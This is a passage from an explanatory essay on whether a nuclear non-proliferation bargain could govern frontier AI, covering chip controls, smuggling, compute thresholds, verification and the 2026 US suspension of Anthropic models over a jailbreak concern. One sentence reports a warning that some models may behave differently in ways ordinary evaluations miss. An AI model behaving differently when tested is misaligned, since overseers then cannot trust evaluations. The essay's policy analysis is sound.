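| Remote use of AI models or cloud computing | The leader can cut it off | It loses everything at once |
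| Money | It keeps what it has received | Payments stop |

Benefits that the leader can take back are safer to give, because a country that cheats would lose them, but they are worth less to a country that does not trust the leader. Irrevocable benefits are more convincing, but a country could keep them even after cheating.

### The American order of June 2026

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly remote access can disappear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government told the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no way to check the nationality of all its users, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter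 gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and thought the example it had seen was minor.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions entirely, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign users regained access to Fable the next day.

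The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. It also casts doubt on whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein also argued that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should use this power.

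The order is worrying for a country considering a bargain because it was not part of one, and the foreign users who lost access had not broken any agreement. If an American ally had given up building its own models in exchange for access to Fable, it would have lost that access in an evening over a problem it had nothing to do with. The interruption was short, though, and American customers lost access too, so a government might hesitate to do this often. But a country that runs its hospitals or tax system on a foreign model may not want to depend on that hesitation.

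One partial way around the dilemma would be for the leader to release the weights of an older model each time it trains a better one. This option is the closest to Stafford and Trager's deal. The recipient could keep what it received, and the leader would stay ahead. But China's open models reduce the value of this offer, and even an older model may be dangerous if misused.

Another option is to put chips in the recipient's country with built-in hardware controls that might allow ordinary use but block large training runs. Dennis and colleagues say this needs much more research. It also would not remove the recipient's dependence, because someone else would still set the limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what other countries could do if the party controlling AI development broke its promises, and no proposal has a good answer yet.

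### Is it fair?

A deal that both sides would keep could still be bad for the weaker side. In the 1960s, non-aligned countries and the superpowers' allies called the NPT discriminatory because it divided its members into two classes, and the slow progress on disarmament since then has strengthened their case. An AI bargain could create a similar division in a technology that affects far more of the economy than nuclear technology does.

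Many critics worry that poorer countries could come to depend on AI that richer ones control. Dennis and colleagues cite Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, among the experts who warn of this. They also warn that a leading country could restrict ordinary trade in a technology and then demand concessions for relaxing the restrictions. Some countries might see Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement this way.

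The record of benefit sharing in other fields is discouraging. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that developing countries have given researchers access to their genetic resources but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics. They expect AI benefit sharing, on its present course, to increase the power of the United States and China.

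Governments and the UN make related complaints. In Shanghai, Xi criticised countries for "placing one's own security above that of other countries" and said closer partnerships could prevent "historical injustice in AI". A Chinese official quoted by the state-owned China Daily (2026) rejected "closed and exclusive development models". China is not a neutral critic, since it is a leading AI state and gains influence when other countries adopt its models. Guterres, who has less to gain, also warned that AI could repeat the old digital divide between North and South.

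The best reply is probably that restraint is itself a benefit. Poorer countries have fewer resources to deal with an AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, so they have a lot to gain from preventing one. But this supports a bargain only if the bargain makes the leaders safer too, and a scheme like NPT+ might not.

Supporters can also reply that the division, unlike the NPT's, need not be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end eventually. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for lifting them is several years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Such a condition is better than the NPT's fixed date for deciding who may have the bomb, but someone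 has to judge when it is met, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

Giving other countries more say would help. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report on seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that the G7 countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries were party to none. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its huge market to demand better terms, including the means to develop frontier AI at home. Those terms would be fairer to India, but helping it develop frontier AI would defeat the purpose of the bargain, which is to limit who builds it.

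Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine redistribution of AI's gains and transfers of technology with limits on dangerous capabilities. It is hard to transfer skills and equipment without also helping a country build what the limits forbid. Dennis and colleagues consider narrow tools for health care and farming less risky to share, and poor countries could benefit from them a great deal. But a country with a realistic chance of building frontier AI is unlikely to give up that chance in exchange for these tools.

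## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the model to fit?

Even a fair bargain would fail if countries could turn it down and get dangerous AI anyway. The NPT has held up as well as it has partly because bomb material is hard to make and fairly easy to recognise. Neither is likely to be true of dangerous AI.

### Who controls the chips?

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium and, judging by the number of suppliers, they should be easier to control. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 makers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to O'Keefe. Controls would also not affect most of the chip industry, because only about one chip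 in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

Having few chip makers does not prevent smuggling. Chips are small, give off no radiation and have many legal buyers. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, smugglers had probably brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations already cover the equivalent of nearly 300,000, although prosecutors have not yet proved most of those cases in court.

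Later evidence suggests that the problem is not small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

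Nuclear controls leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the NPT survived. Leaks matter less than whether the controls still hold a determined country back, and so far the controls on AI chips do. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

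The most direct critique of the comparison, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argues that this dominance is temporary because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. They are trying, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The dominance could therefore last for the rest of the decade, long enough for a bargain based on chips to be worth something.

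### A large advantage in chips, a small lead in AI

The American advantage in chips has not produced a similar advantage in AI models. Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government centre that evaluates AI models) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap. "Open-weight" models have weights that anyone can download.

| Models | Compared with | Average or estimated lag | Source |
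|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | US frontier | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 | Frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Best closed models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model for cyber tasks, autumn 2026 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of just 2.7% between the scores of the top American and Chinese models. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because it compares the models' scores and not when they reached them.

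DW reports that Chinese companies responded to American chip restrictions by concentrating on open models with "good enough" technology. AI Frontiers had warned that export controls encourage substitutes like these. If open models are sufficient for most business and military purposes, countries have less reason to want the chips that a bargain would offer.

Another part may be copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can do this through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A developer can therefore improve its model by buying answers from a rival's, whereas buying electricity from someone else's reactor doesn't give the buyer enriched uranium. The committee is not a neutral judge of Chinese engineering, however, and a company that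 depends on copying would find it hard to take the lead. American companies can also try to prevent distillation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a crackdown on distillation and the export controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Open-weight models already in circulation are harder to deal with because no one can recall a file from everybody who has copied it, whereas a supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. An international agency would struggle to track it any better in 190 countries.

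Reaching any given level of AI capability takes less computation each year, while a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. How much this difference weakens the nuclear comparison depends on which AI models are dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from the most capable models at any time, chip controls are useful, because building those models takes enormous numbers of chips. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as enough knowledge to help someone make a pathogen, chip controls only delay the spread of that capability.

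### Is there a line between safe and dangerous AI?

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and bombs typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. Enrichment levels don't cleanly separate civilian from military use, since reactor fuel has already been through well over half of the enrichment work a bomb requires. But an IAEA inspector can measure how enriched a sample is and check how much material a plant has.

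AI has no equivalent measurement. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known poisons, such as the nerve agent VX, and many were new molecules that the software predicted would be far more toxic. Similar methods help find medicines, so it would be hard to ban the dangerous use without also banning the beneficial one.

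AI Frontiers argues for abandoning the non-proliferation model because AI has so many uses. It says AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate degrees like weapons. The comparison is weak because a country needs years to train a physicist but can copy a model in an afternoon. Still, AI Frontiers is right that most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons, and a bargain would need some way to avoid restricting them.

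One candidate is the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer knows before starting whether a run will cross it. It also exempts almost everyone because, as Belfield points out, only a few companies can afford such runs, and only once or twice a year.

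Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Even under the cap on computation that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could match GPT-4 in just under three years if methods kept improving at the rate they estimate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that better training data would also allow progress under a cap.

Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it applies only to the newest systems, which makes sense if those are the main danger. But to keep every model below a fixed level of ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold repeatedly. Each reduction would affect more companies, and countries that agreed to limit a few giant projects might end up having to police universities as well.

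Testing the model itself, as O'Keefe proposes, is more direct. But a model can only be tested once it exists, and by then someone might steal it. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal hacking groups, let alone a government. Tests can also miss things. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Users can also modify an open-weight model after it passes.

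It is probably best to use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what developers may do with those models. This could work well for national licensing, but it is less suitable for a treaty between rivals, who would have to agree on what a test result meant before they could agree that one of them had broken the treaty.

### Does a small lead matter?

Even a single crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. AI Frontiers argues that AI is different because its strategic value increases gradually with performance, as with aircraft or engines. If that is right, it is hard to say what non-leading states would be giving up. An AI treaty would have to set a limit at some level of performance, because there would be no distinct weapon to renounce as there is under the NPT.

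For most purposes this seems correct. An army that plans its deliveries with a six-month-old model is not much worse off than one with the latest. But tests of hacking ability in 2026 suggest that gradual improvement can produce sudden differences. British and American government testers tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while leading American models did so in 20 tasks. For an attacker who needs to get into a computer, that gap is close to the difference between having a weapon and not having one.

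But the advantage may not last. By Barry's measure, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and an early bomb would still be formidable today. A hacking tool, by contrast, is less useful after defenders have had half a year to repair the flaws it exploits, so a short lead can matter a great deal, but only briefly.

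AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be all-or-nothing if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. That dismissal is too quick here, because the strictest proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence. An all-or-nothing superintelligence would make AI more like the bomb in one way, but it would also make an NPT-style division more alarming. The Soviet Union got the bomb second and could still deter the United States with it. A country that came second to superintelligence might have no such protection, so asking it to stand aside would require much more trust than the NPT did.

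### Did the superpowers have to be vulnerable first?

A 2025 report by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, gives a different reason to doubt that an AI treaty is near. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises their argument. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only after each superpower could devastate the other. By then both had an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

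The timing supports the argument that the superpowers had to be vulnerable to each other before they would cooperate on non-proliferation, but this is a single case. They had other reasons to act in the 1960s, since China tested its first bomb in 1964 and the Soviet Union was anxious to keep West Germany from getting one. Mutual vulnerability may have helped without being necessary. The claim that the United States and China lack a shared view of AI's dangers is harder to dispute, whereas after 1945 even governments that disagreed about almost everything else had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

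Mutual vulnerability could also come from the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power threatens to sabotage the other's AI infrastructure to deter it from seeking dominance through superintelligence. This would give both sides something to lose before either had superintelligence. It would be dangerous if one side misjudged the other's progress, so it depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing.

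### What could inspectors check?

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and a model of cooling equipment to estimate that the computers at a site in Inner Mongolia draw 170 megawatts and have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Countries can therefore estimate how much AI a rival could run without needing the rival's permission, much as the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos.

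Inspectors with permission could learn more. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The delay in the reply can also indicate roughly where the chip is. Inspectors would then visit randomly selected racks to check the equipment for tampering.

None of this yet shows what the chips are computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer a hospital's questions, and Belfield's auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use. Engineers have proposed hardware that could prove how a chip was used without revealing a company's secrets. But according to O'Keefe, nobody knows how well it would withstand a well-resourced government or whether countries could verify a deal at an acceptable cost.

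Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to start from. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the smuggled chips in China could fill about eight data centres the size of Horinger. A government that wanted to cheat could declare its legal chips, allow inspections, and train a forbidden model on the smuggled ones.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging in some respects. The IAEA's standard agreement for full inspections dates only from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the agency's founding, so an AI agency would not need to have everything ready when it is founded. Hatz reports Baker's argument that AI verification could be manageable if countries concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the leading AI states would have to accept checks that the nuclear powers largely escaped. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a cyber weapon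 loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas inspectors can count explosives without making them less powerful.

### Private companies and the pace of change

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build most frontier AI. This could make a bargain easier to enforce, because there would be few companies to inspect. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

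Unlike makers of nuclear weapons, AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. They also have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its own trade secrets, as Belfield recounts.

Speed may be a bigger problem than ownership. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a country outside an agreement could catch up with its members soon after getting enough chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* therefore recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of such a country. But a member that wanted to break out could use the same clause, and might have a new data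 centre ready by the time it left.

The growth of the world's AI computing power helps inspectors in one way. The smuggled chips in China were about 3% of the total at the end of 2025, and they will be a smaller share each year. A hidden stockpile will therefore become less useful for reaching the frontier, but no less useful for reaching a given level of dangerous capability.

### Would another model fit better?

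Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, others study failures such as the Baruch Plan, and others use the ambition of the 1940s to get radical ideas taken seriously. This is a good defence of studying the comparison, but it gives much less support for copying the NPT, because Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires the technologies to be more alike.

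AI Frontiers argues for building instead on institutions that manage widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO's members agree on safety standards for flying, and each government applies them to its own airlines and airports without having to give up aircraft. Standards like these could suit most AI, and governments could start with the regulators they already have.

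The aviation model is closer to a bargain than its supporters suggest. The United States checks whether other governments enforce ICAO's standards and can refuse new routes to airlines from countries that do not enforce them. O'Keefe's and Belfield's schemes share the same basic idea of access in exchange for safety rules. The main difference is that aviation rules govern how countries use a technology and do not reserve its most powerful forms for a few of them.

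Nuclear power regulation offers another model, separate from the treaty. Before starting a reactor, operators must show a regulator that certain risks are below a set level, and some of the researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to do the same. But aviation and reactor safety improved by learning from accidents that were terrible yet limited. Regulators can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor while they find out what went wrong. They could not halt the use of an open-weight model in this way, and an accident with superintelligence might leave nobody able to investigate.
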